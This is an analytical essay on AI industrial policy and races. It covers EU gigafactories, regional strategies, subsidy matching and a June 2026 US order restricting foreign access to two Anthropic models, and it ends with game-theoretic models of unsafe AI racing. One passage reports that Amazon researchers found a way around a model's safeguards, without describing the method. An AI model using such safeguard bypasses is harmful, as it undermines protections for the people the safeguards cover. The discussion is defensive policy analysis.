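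DeepSeek's R1 model encouraged people who thought that a latecomer could catch up, but reports that DeepSeek had trained its models cheaply also weakened the case for giant data centres. The Commission took R1 as encouragement and rejected the argument against giant data centres. Its AI Continent plan concedes that developers had made models more efficient, but says that frontier models still need vast amounts of computing power.

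### Which continents had already acted

The April 2025 plan can't have set off most of the main regional initiatives elsewhere, because they are older. Earlier European policy may have had some influence, or the investments announced more recently in Brussels and Washington may have led other regions to raise their own.

The African Union's executive council endorsed a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024, nine months before the EU plan. It originated in October 2019, when African ministers meeting in Sharm el-Sheikh asked for a common African position on AI. The strategy treats AI as a means of development in areas such as farming, health and education, and calls for data and systems that suit African languages and cultures. It draws mainly on Agenda 2063, the African Union's long-term development programme, and on international texts such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. The strategy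 reflects a worry about exclusion and dependence on technology made elsewhere, rather than an ambition to overtake a rival.

The strategy had no large budget of its own. In early April 2025, a few days before the EU published its plan, a summit in Kigali proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund that would draw on public, private and charitable money. InvestAI had been launched two months earlier and may have encouraged African leaders to name a large figure, but the dates don't support a stronger claim. The $60 billion was a target, and it was far more ambitious relative to African budgets than InvestAI was relative to European ones.

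Southeast Asia's shared AI policy concerns how companies should use the technology. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a guide to AI governance and ethics in February 2024 and added advice on generative AI a year later. The guide is voluntary, has no investment fund behind it and draws heavily on Singapore's earlier framework for companies. Reuters reported in October 2023 that EU officials had toured Asia to persuade governments to adopt European-style rules, while ASEAN was drafting a more business-friendly text. ASEAN knew the European model and chose a lighter approach. Its members had a clear economic reason to do so because they compete for technology companies, though ASEAN rarely imposes binding rules on them in any field.

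Singapore also funds SEA-LION, a family of language models for the region, and announced a programme of 70 million Singapore dollars (about $52 million) in December 2023. The models cover languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese, which leading American and Chinese developers had served less well than their own. SEA-LION can be seen as a response to this gap in foreign models, but it was hardly an attempt to beat them, as $52 million would not have paid for a frontier model.

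Latin American governments took a similar course with even less money. At a meeting in Santiago in October 2023, they declared support for ethical AI and agreed to work towards a regional council. They adopted a roadmap at a second meeting, in Montevideo in October 2024. UNESCO helped to organise both. Chile's national AI centre leads work on Latam-GPT, a language model built with institutions from across the region. The project began in 2023 and aims to give the model better knowledge of Latin American history, speech and institutions. Its reported budget was about $550,000, and its developers started from Llama, a model that the American company Meta released for others to adapt. The region gets a more suitable model this way but still relies on an American company for the foundation.

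Brazil, acting alone, presented a larger plan in July 2024, worth 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) over four years and including a powerful supercomputer. Europe's influence has been strongest in legislation, and Brazil is an example. In December 2024 its Senate passed an AI bill that, like the EU's AI Act, sorts systems by level of risk. Brazilian legislators could copy the Act's structure for far less than the billions needed to build a gigafactory.

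The Gulf governments began early and acted separately, with no common AI programme comparable to the EU's. The United Arab Emirates published an AI strategy in October 2017, and Saudi Arabia followed in 2020 with a target of about $20 billion in investment by 2030. Unlike the African, Southeast Asian and Latin American initiatives, these national programmes aim to build computing capacity at frontier scale. In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the Emirati and US governments announced a data-centre campus with a planned power supply of five gigawatts. Saudi Arabia launched a state-owned AI company, Humain, the same week.

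These announcements came five weeks after the EU plan, but their timing followed Trump's visit and the American decision to permit chip sales. Washington had already influenced the Emirati programme. G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, agreed to cut its ties to Chinese suppliers before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. Simmons and colleagues call this kind of outside pressure coercion, and here it worked through access to American technology. The Emirates don't belong clearly to any one bloc. Their investment company MGX put money into Stargate, and in February 2025 the country promised €30–50 billion for an AI campus in France, so the same government was helping to fund both the American and European programmes.

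### What 74 similar strategies can prove

The order in which the regional texts appeared rules out the EU's 2025 plan as their starting point, but it does not show whether governments copied one another earlier, as national AI strategies spread around the world. Faveri and Bhasin have assembled the widest evidence on this question. They searched for strategies in 205 states, including some outside the United Nations, and found that 95 had published one by the end of 2025. They counted only documents that dealt strictly with AI and covered a whole country, which excluded general digital strategies and plans for one industry.

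They then read 74 national documents and three regional ones, from the EU, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic group. They gave each document a 1 for every theme it contained and a 0 for every theme it lacked. The themes fall into goals (what a government wants), approaches (how it hopes to get there) and principles (the standards it promises to respect).

The most common goals are much the same everywhere. Supporting AI research appears in 71 of the 74 national documents, ethical use in 68, building national capacity in 61 and becoming an AI leader in 59. Human rights appear in only 23, and national security in 15. Fewer than 30 documents focus on legislation or call for public consultation.

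Fifty-nine documents set a goal of AI leadership, but the governments that wrote them can't all have meant to overtake the United States. The theme includes the more modest ambition of leading one's own region. Kenya's strategy, for example, aims to make the country Africa's leading AI hub. Faveri and Bhasin have no category for whether a strategy names a rival or a model country, so their counts can't separate fear of China from a wish to attract investors who might otherwise go to a neighbour.

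The low figure for national security is also ambiguous. It could mean that most governments saw AI as an economic matter, which would fit economic competition and emulation better than security dilemmas. But Faveri and Bhasin point out that governments often put military plans in separate documents, some of them secret. The gap between ethics and human rights is easier to interpret. Almost every government promises ethical AI, but far fewer commit to rights that a citizen might be able to enforce. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", and the pattern resembles the labour treaties that countries ratified without raising welfare spending.

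The publication dates are evidence against a large effect from recent European or American plans. Governments published 18 of the 74 documents in 2019, more than in any other year, and only five in 2025. Even if the AI Continent plan had inspired all five, it would account for less than a tenth of the collection. China's 2017 plan is early enough to have influenced most of the others, and so is Canada's from the same year, which Faveri and Bhasin describe as widely regarded as the first national AI strategy. Governments could have used Canada's plan as a model without fearing Canada as a rival.

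In a comparison of regional AI strategies with national ones, the closest match is between the African Union's strategy and those of African countries. Only two goals in the African national strategies are missing from the continental one. In Europe, national governments share the Commission's aims on the economy, skills and regulation, but give less attention to diversity and inclusion and more to human rights and national security. The Nordic-Baltic text shares broad values with its members' strategies, but few practical measures.

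Faveri and Bhasin suggest that African governments with small policy staffs used the continental strategy as a template. That may be true of some, such as Kenya, which published its strategy in March 2025. But Mauritius published its strategy in 2018 and Rwanda's policy dates from 2023, before the continental strategy existed, so neither could have used it. The early national strategies may instead have influenced the African Union's. A long regional document will also match its members' strategies more often than a short declaration will, because it has room for more themes.

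Similarities between European strategies also don't show which one influenced the other. Faveri and Bhasin treat the AI Continent plan as the EU's regional strategy, but most European governments had published national strategies years before. A French or German strategy that resembles the 2025 plan may have influenced it, or both may draw on the coordinated plan of 2018.

Faveri and Bhasin also read only English texts. They say they excluded 11 strategies for this reason, but their appendix marks 20 countries' strategies as being in other languages. Six of these countries are Latin American or Caribbean, including Argentina, Chile and Colombia, so the collection offers little evidence about that region. Indonesia, the largest country in ASEAN, is missing too. Each updated strategy counts as a new document, so the 74 documents do not represent 74 countries, and a government that often revises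 its plan gets more weight.

The scoring doesn't measure how much any government did. A strategy gets the same 1 for supporting research whether the government promises one research grant or builds ten laboratories. The scoring also doesn't test why the texts resemble each other. Faveri and Bhasin call the causes "underexplored", yet they also describe the spread of strategies as a structured process of cumulative adoption in which early movers set the language. That description is plausible, but counts of themes by year would look much the same if each government had hired similar consultants or read the same UNESCO recommendation.

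### Matching money as evidence of rivalry

Spending is a better place to look for rivalry than strategy documents. A ministry can easily add a paragraph on ethical AI to its strategy, but to subsidise a product it has to take money from other uses and defend the choice to a finance minister. Subsidies are also more specific than strategies. Two governments that both praise innovation may just be following a fashion. If one subsidises a certain type of battery and the other subsidises the same type five months later, coincidence is less likely, and the dates show who went first.

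Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern in subsidies by China, the EU and the United States from 2021 to 2023 in *The Return of Industrial Policy in Data*, an International Monetary Fund working paper. When one of the three subsidized a product, another followed with a subsidy for the same product within a year 73.8 percent of the time on average.

That figure is the unweighted average of six probabilities, one for each ordered pair, such as the EU after China or China after the EU. The EU introduced a subsidy within a year after a Chinese one in 93 percent of cases, and the United States did so in 82 percent. China followed American subsidies in only 55 percent of cases. China may react less to others, or outsiders may learn of fewer Chinese subsidies.

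The result lacks a comparison with how often governments grant subsidies anyway, so it does not prove retaliation. If the EU's institutions and member states subsidised a certain type of steel at random about four times every three years, regardless of what others did, the chance of at least one subsidy in any given twelve months would be about 74 percent. A Chinese subsidy would then seem to be answered as often as the study reports, even though no EU subsidy was a response to it. The 93 percent for the EU is particularly open to this doubt, because a subsidy from any of 27 national governments can count as a match.

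The timing of the subsidies provides a little more evidence. On average, the probability of a matching subsidy was 62.5 percent after six months, and the next six months added only about 11 points. If governments had acted at a steady random rate, the second half-year would have added about twice as much. We would expect this early bunching if governments react to each other, but it would also appear if some products attracted constant subsidies from everyone and others hardly any.

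During these years, the pandemic disrupted supplies, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 raised energy prices and alarmed governments about imports from hostile countries. Three governments could therefore all have decided to support medicines or solar panels without responding to one another. Evenett and colleagues ran a further test on data from 2023 and found that governments tended to act on products that others had targeted the year before. They controlled for differences between countries and between broad industries, but their data did not let them control for everything specific to a single product. A sudden need for a product in many countries could therefore still look like governments responding to one another. They call the regressions exploratory and report only correlations.

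Domestic politics also played a part. Governments introduced more measures when an election was due that year or the next. They also favoured industries in which their country was already strong, which may reflect the lobbying power of established companies. Of the measures with a stated motive, 37 percent aimed at competitiveness, 28 percent at climate goals and 20 percent at national security or geopolitics. A subsidy can both serve a domestic lobby and respond to a foreign rival, and the government may state only one of these reasons.

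A follow-up, *Industrial Policy Since the Great Financial Crisis* (Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025), deals better with shared shocks. It covers more than 34,000 measures from 2009 to 2023, including trade restrictions as well as subsidies. For each product, the economists compared a country's new measures with those other exporters already had in place, after removing whatever affected the product worldwide that year. In the earlier periods, countries added fewer measures where other exporters had more. From the 2015–2021 period onwards, they added more where other exporters had more, and the link was stronger still in 2017–2023. The economists call this "suggestive" of tit-for-tat.

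Their caution is justified. When they split the years after 2020 by richer and poorer countries, the link could not be distinguished from zero in either group. The method also has little variation to use, because within one product and one year, the figure for "other countries' measures" differs between France and Japan, for example, only because each country's own measures are excluded from its figure. The results by motive are more informative about the kind of rivalry. The link with other countries' measures was positive both before and after 2020 for measures that governments justified by national security or secure supplies, and negative in both periods for competitiveness and climate measures. This fits the security dilemma better than a general competition for industry, though the effect was small and weakened after 2020.

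Neither study covers AI strategies or models. The nearest products are chips, which the EU and the United States both spent money on at about the same time. Congress authorised support for American chip factories in January 2021. Von der Leyen announced a European Chips Act that September, and her Commission proposed it in February 2022 with a headline figure of €43 billion, again a mixture of public and private money. Congress provided $52.7 billion in August 2022. Supporters on each side pointed to the other's plans and to China's. But a worldwide chip shortage had been stopping car production on both continents since early 2021, so each side had a reason to act regardless of what the other did.

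## The American order of June 2026 against foreign access to two AI models

The chip rule that worried the Commission in January 2025 limited what other countries could build. In June 2026 the US government went further and barred foreigners from using two finished AI models. It gave a security reason and withdrew the order within three weeks. By then the Commission had cited the order as proof that Europe relied too heavily on American technology.

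### From the order to its withdrawal

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards blocked requests that might help a cyberattack. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that would use it for defence. Anthropic had kept an earlier Mythos model from general release in April because it was so good at finding security flaws. About 200 firms had access to that earlier model by June (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

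Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a letter that the company now needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, and left its older models running.

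Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. In July a congresswoman asked Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, about a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on his department's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global.

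Anthropic thought the bypass was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the evening of the order, said the technique had turned up only simple flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that nobody can yet make a model impossible to trick, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

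The company had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but two days later more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting it. The government also seems to have had an earlier chance to object, since a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release.

Barring foreigners was an odd remedy for a weak safeguard, because an American criminal could exploit the same weakness. In *Keeping Europe's Technological Choices Open*, Ballesteros cites reporting that the restriction was simply a quick and legally available way to force a general pause. If so, the order is weaker evidence of rivalry than its wording suggests. But Lutnick named China and Russia, and American organisations regained access first, so fear of rivals probably wasn't just a pretext.

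The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says that part of the order relied on country-specific rules, and finds no precedent for using them to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide. The Commerce Department had also advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software isn't an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada went to court. The compulsory order also came as a surprise, because ten days earlier the White House had set up a voluntary process for companies to work with the government on new models.

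On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved American organisations and their foreign employees. He withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Frenkel and Swanson, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models and fix them, and to work with the government on standards for these and future models. IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) also lists a duty to report malicious activity immediately.

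Anthropic's own list of commitments is more specific. The company promised government evaluators earlier access to models that matter for national security and to their safeguards, and said its engineers would work beside them during tests. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses, to supply staff and computing power for joint research, and to help write a voluntary industry standard.

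The order led to some extra safety work. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though the filter also refuses more harmless requests. At the government's request, OpenAI initially released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners. In both cases a government worried about foreign rivals pushed for more caution, whereas people usually fear that a race will lead to less.

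After one company's researchers found a flaw in another company's product, the product was unavailable for nineteen days. A less visible harm may be that the next researcher who finds a bypass hesitates to tell anyone, while a competitor is too quick to report one. Anthropic responded by inviting outsiders to submit bypasses and starting to draft, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, a common scale for how serious a bypass is. The scale would help only if the government used it too, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) still described the rules for new models as ad hoc on the day the order ended.

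### Europe's choice between building models and bargaining for access

Within a day of the order, on 13 June, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the suspension reinforced the need for European technological sovereignty, according to ECO's *IA* (2026), a Portuguese news report. He later added that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". These were statements, and the Commission's nearest decision came before the order. It had already presented a package of laws to strengthen European cloud companies and secure the supply of chips, which *EC bigs up its tech sovereignty 'package'* (Le Maistre, 2026) described eight days before the order.

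European researchers saw the order as a warning but drew different conclusions from it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models, since the United States could shut off American ones at any time. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", meaning joint investment in models, chip design and efficient computing. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen thought Europe needed several suppliers, because companies might stop releasing models that anyone can download.

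Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute didn't believe that Europe could compete with models like Fable 5. He proposed securing access to them by contract, tying the contracts to investment in data centres, and backing them with credible threats in trade policy. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen said that the French company Mistral had fallen far behind in two years and that Europe lacked both the large data centres and the electricity needed to compete.

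The order exposed a weakness in Röttger's proposal. Anthropic cut off its paying customers across Europe because no contract with a company binds the American government. The proposal would therefore have to depend mostly on its trade threats. Europe could threaten to withhold the Dutch machines needed to make the most advanced chips, but withholding them would be expensive for both sides. Rieck's proposal avoids that problem, but it would take years to carry out, and until then European users would be as exposed as they were in June.

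European companies showed little willingness to pay more for independence. In Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, Francesca Musiani of the French research centre CNRS says that most of them worry about sovereignty more than they used to but still put productivity and performance first. A European model that performed worse than its American rivals would therefore need public money or customers with no alternative.

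Much of the debate that summer was about *Europe 2031*, a fictional account of how Europe could lose control of its future by March 2031. The story starts from real events and an estimate that Europe has five percent of the world's AI compute and America eighty percent. In its *Summary*, access to the best models becomes "a favour, not a right", because Washington decides which trusted partners get them first. Europe then spends heavily on sovereignty but acquires nothing the Americans need.

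The scenario's proposals are closer to Röttger's than to Rieck's. Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* reports that the scenario calls for Europe to build data centres with American cloud companies in return for access. Kaltheuner, a critic of the scenario, says it also calls for putting 15 percent of the world's AI compute in Europe by 2031, loosening labour protections, and forming a coalition of middle powers in which the Netherlands, Germany and France would bargain alongside countries such as the UK, Canada, Japan and South Korea.

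In *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, Kaltheuner complains that within weeks the debate among European elites moved from how to achieve sovereignty to how to get access at any cost. She argues that the Europe 2031 scenario shows what happens if Europe ignores a real danger, but not what happens if Europe commits itself and the danger never arrives. *Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry*, a reply on an online forum, suggests one way the danger could fail to arrive. Losing access to the newest American model may hardly matter if advances in the best models quickly spread to copies.

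Anthropic's tests give the reply some support. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found in the Amazon report. But Anthropic described finding them as routine defensive work, well short of what Mythos 5 can do, so the tests are weak evidence of how fast the most advanced abilities spread.

Governments elsewhere had the same cause for concern, because the order covered every country. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but British users still lost access. Yet these governments had started their own AI programmes well before June 2026, so the order can't have prompted them to begin. India approved a programme worth about $1.25 billion in March 2024, and Japan began subsidising domestic model developers the same year. Canada announced a domestic computing strategy worth 2 billion Canadian dollars in December 2024.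 In 2025 the UK promised up to £500 million for a sovereign AI unit, South Korea picked five teams to build national models, and the Gulf states were already building data centres at frontier scale. If the order enlarged any of these programmes, the increase should appear in budgets adopted after June 2026.

### What changed in the gigafactory programme

On 30 July, seven weeks after the order, the EU asked for bids to build up to seven AI gigafactories, and the press reported a total of €30 billion. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and national governments buy supercomputers together, was in charge. The earlier plan was for up to five sites and €20 billion, according to Commersant's *European Commission and the European Investment Bank Group will support the development*. Going by the dates alone, Washington's order appears to have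 added two gigafactories and €10 billion.

The American order almost certainly did not prompt the EU's AI gigafactory programme. Officials presented the programme to interested companies on 16 June, the second working day after the order, and their slides, EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), already included four medium sites and three large ones. The slides describe all details as preliminary, but a tender for seven data centres takes longer than a weekend to design. The regulation that made the programme possible had been in force since 20 January.

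According to the slides, the EU would pay €100 million towards the first phase of each medium site and €200 million towards that of each large one, for a total of €1 billion. A later expansion would add an estimated €400 million per medium site and €800 million per large one, or €4 billion more. National governments would match the EU's €5 billion, and public money could cover at most a third of the investment in computing equipment. That gives €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private money, the same split that DW reported in July.

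Most of this money isn't secure. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) counts only about €1 billion as a firm EU commitment, with national governments expected to match it. The rest of the EU's share depends on the budget that begins in 2028, and officials expect investors to contribute the private €20 billion.

The programme also grew less than the headline suggests. Five sites with 100,000 processors each would have had 500,000. Together, the seven sites must have at least 600,000 once complete, but only 220,000 in the first phase. The new rules also count processors in H100 equivalents, based on a chip Nvidia launched in 2022, so a site with newer chips could qualify with fewer.

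The order didn't speed the programme up either. The Commission had planned to open the bidding in late 2025 and then in early 2026. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), published on 30 July, set a deadline of 12 November. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), the deadline is now 3 December for large sites and 4 February 2027 for medium ones. The February date gives national governments time to finish their budget procedures, which they would presumably have done faster if they had panicked over American models.

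The July announcement gives sovereignty and strategic autonomy as its aims and does not mention the American order. The June slides had already required that an EU-controlled company lead each site and that subcontractors not be subject to foreign laws. These conditions still allow considerable dependence on foreign companies. Large foreign cloud companies may become main customers and run their own share of the capacity, and European chips are welcome but not compulsory. The sites will therefore most likely run on American processors, which Washington can also restrict. Data centres also do not supply models, so even if all seven had been running in June, they would not have given Europeans access to Fable 5.

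The order may still have made finance ministers more willing to pay. *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (Haeck, 2026) names Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain as backers of the largest sites. If fear of another shutdown influenced them, their final commitments should be larger than the amounts they were discussing in the spring. Until those figures are known, the evidence supports at most the claim that the order strengthened the case for an existing programme.

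### Security measures and the number of developers

That better argument is a problem for anyone who wants governments to be able to stop dangerous models. Suppose a government restricts a model it thinks is unsafe, foreign customers lose something they depend on, and their governments decide to build their own models. Any later agreement on testing or delay then has to include the new developers, and one refusal may be enough to prevent it. The newcomers have more reason than most to refuse, since they are behind and a delay would keep them there. This would be another security dilemma, because a measure that reduced the danger from one model would have made later models harder to control.

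The process hasn't got that far in Europe. The obstacles that Geiping lists make a European rival to Fable 5 unlikely for some years, despite the Commission's statements about sovereignty. Foreign companies could respond more quickly and cheaply by switching to downloadable Chinese models. A developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, and users can often remove its safeguards, so in that respect the world would be less safe than if those companies had kept using Fable 5. In August a group of US senators asked the administration to publish its standards for restricting models. They wrote that clear standards would preserve the incentive to build and use trusted American models (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

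People who want more suppliers can reasonably reply that if two countries control all the best models, they can trade access for political favours, and everyone else has to accept their judgement of what is safe. Having several suppliers would also let a regulator recall a dangerous model without causing chaos, because hospitals and banks could switch to another the same day. If everybody depended on one model, the regulator would be under great pressure to leave it in use. *Europe 2031* goes further and argues that global AI will become safer only if Europe competes at the frontier. The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* reports that critics think the scenario ignores AI safety.

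Whether more suppliers would help safety depends largely on what they supply. Europe could use its gigafactories to run models that companies elsewhere have released, which would make it less dependent without adding another frontier developer. Hein's warning applies here, because those companies could stop releasing models. A European company that trained frontier models would reduce dependence more, and the AI Act would apply to it. But it would start far behind, and investors and governments would press it to catch up quickly. The gigafactory tender does little to counter that pressure. According to the June slides, bidders earn points for cybersecurity and a trustworthy service, but no award criterion concerns safety tests on the models that customers train in the gigafactories.

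## An experiment and formal models of unsafe development in a race

For more than a decade, game theorists have built abstract models of Europe's position, that of a latecomer under pressure to catch up. The models show which assumptions lead to the conclusion that a race makes developers careless and which would reverse it, but they can't predict what a particular government will do. In 2026 two researchers published an experiment in which people played such a race against each other.

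### A race in which safety costs speed

Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In this model, n teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a random capability c, uniformly distributed between 0 and a maximum µ. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

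A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures hostility. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Precautions can lower a team's score by at most 1, so µ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 10, a team gains little by dropping all its precautions, but if µ is 0.5, dropping them can outweigh any difference in skill.

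Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams are then in the same position, so we can look for a safety level that each would choose if it expected the others to choose it too. (This is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing course alone.) Let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), which is se, so the team gains εse/µ.
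- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. This costs it ε/n.

The team has no reason to move in either direction when the gain equals the cost, so se/µ = 1/n, and therefore

s = µ/(en).

If µ is larger than en, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, each chooses 1/5, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

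Extra teams reduce what a team expects to lose by cutting corners, because a team with a one-in-five chance of winning will probably never have to use the unsafe system it was prepared to build. They don't increase what it gains, since ε/µ doesn't depend on n. This matters to the argument about European frontier models, because a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent. But that figure assumes the third team is as likely as the others to be the most capable, which nobody would claim for Europe at present.

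Now suppose that each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues find that it chooses

s = x/(en − e + 1),

up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams gamble and strong ones can afford to be careful. At full hostility the formula becomes x/n, so only a team with the highest possible capability is as careful as every team was when nobody knew anything. All the others are less careful.

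If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level s depends on its margin Δ over the runner-up. The runner-up can draw level by lowering its own safety to s − Δ. It would then get s − Δ by winning, compared with (1 − e)s by losing. These are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to cut safety and win. At full hostility (e = 1), a leader with a margin of 0.1 accepts a 90 percent chance of disaster.

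Averaging over all the capabilities that chance might hand out gives the overall risk. The table applies the formulas to a few cases.

| Hostility and importance of skill | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, µ = 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
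| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Whether it helps to learn about rivals as well as oneself depends on hostility and on how much skill matters. When teams know only their own capability, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which requires every other team to be weak too. When they know everyone's capability, a dangerous winner requires only that the top two teams be close. Both situations become rarer as µ grows and capabilities spread out, but the chance that every team is weak falls much faster. With less hostility, the runner-up minds losing less, so the leader needs a smaller margin to stay safe, and knowing everyone's capability can become safer than knowing only one's own.

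Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to the case of complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be. Developers now publish test scores with their models, and the American lead over China looks small and visible, but the scores are a poor guide. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of it often fail to measure what they are meant to, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead, which the basic model does not allow for.

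The model can't prove that races reduce safety either, because Armstrong and colleagues wrote that trade-off into the rules by subtracting safety from the score, and no team can stay out of the race. The model is useful for finding out what makes the problem larger or smaller under those rules.

### Leaders, laggards and luck

Unlike Armstrong's model, in which teams choose only once, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a risky technology over time. A disaster would harm both states. Each can use the technology now, or wait until it understands the technology better and risk its rival using it first.

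Stafford and colleagues find that a close race is the most dangerous kind only if the states are moderately hostile or the laggard is weak. A weak laggard has so little chance of winning that cutting corners on safety isn't worth the risk, so it becomes dangerous only once it has caught up. But a hostile laggard that is fairly close behind will cut corners, because that is its best chance of winning. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version of the technology that it understands better, so the shared risk falls.

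This complicates the case for holding a rival back. American chip controls are supposed to preserve a lead over China. If they keep Chinese developers too weak to compete, the model supports the controls on safety grounds. But if they leave China a few months behind and angrier, they may produce the kind of laggard that Stafford and colleagues worry about most. It's hard to say which case applies, because that depends on how much China's leaders would mind losing, and by most accounts they aren't racing to superintelligence. Stafford and colleagues warn against managing the gap as a general policy and think reducing hostility may work better. *The IAEA Solution*, a related paper, explores a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return.

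Their other surprising result is that better safety technology can increase the overall risk. If a weapon has a one-in-four chance of causing a shared disaster, neither side may dare to use it. If engineers reduce the chance to one in ten, both sides may deploy it, so the overall risk rises even though the weapon is safer. Economists call this risk compensation. The effect disappears when states would use even the most dangerous version, because every improvement then reduces the risk.

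Both situations occur in AI. Developers release most new models as soon as they can, so better safeguards on those models should simply reduce risk. Anthropic's Mythos models are closer to the weapon in the example, since the company held the first one back and later publicly released only a version with stronger safeguards, Fable 5. If the safeguards made that release possible, their effect on total risk depends on how well they work.

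Luck is the main addition in the model of Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Armstrong's highest scorer always wins, whereas real research teams can be beaten by a weaker team that happens to try the right idea. Emery-Xu and colleagues give state 1 the following chance of beating state 2:

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)).

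Here k is a state's score, again capability minus safety, and m is a parameter called decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, and 88 percent of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the state with the higher score becomes certain to win, and the model becomes the same as Armstrong's.

In general, the more decisive the race, the more dangerous it is. If a small gain in performance hardly changes who wins, nobody will give up much safety for it. States that know nothing about capabilities, even their own, are still never worse off than states that know only their own. But knowing the rival's capability as well now increases the danger only in very decisive races. In the main numerical example, this starts at an m of about 6, where a score advantage of 0.2 wins roughly 77 percent of the time. In less decisive races, openness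 helps because a state that sees it is far behind will stop cutting corners to catch up.

States act on their beliefs about m, which can be wrong. If officials are convinced that the next model will decide the race, they will sacrifice more safety for a small lead, even if the technology rewards leads only slightly. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn about hype over rapid and certain progress. Talk of an AI race can therefore also do harm by making officials overestimate the value of a lead, even if their opinion of the rival doesn't change.

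Safety also depends on how many states can cause a disaster. In the basic version, only the winner's precautions count. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser runs dangerous tests too. This seems closer to AI, where the second-best laboratory also has a powerful model. Each side then takes less care, because its precautions protect it from only part of the danger. More hostility never makes the race safer in any version, and a state takes less care when its rival is less concerned about a disaster.

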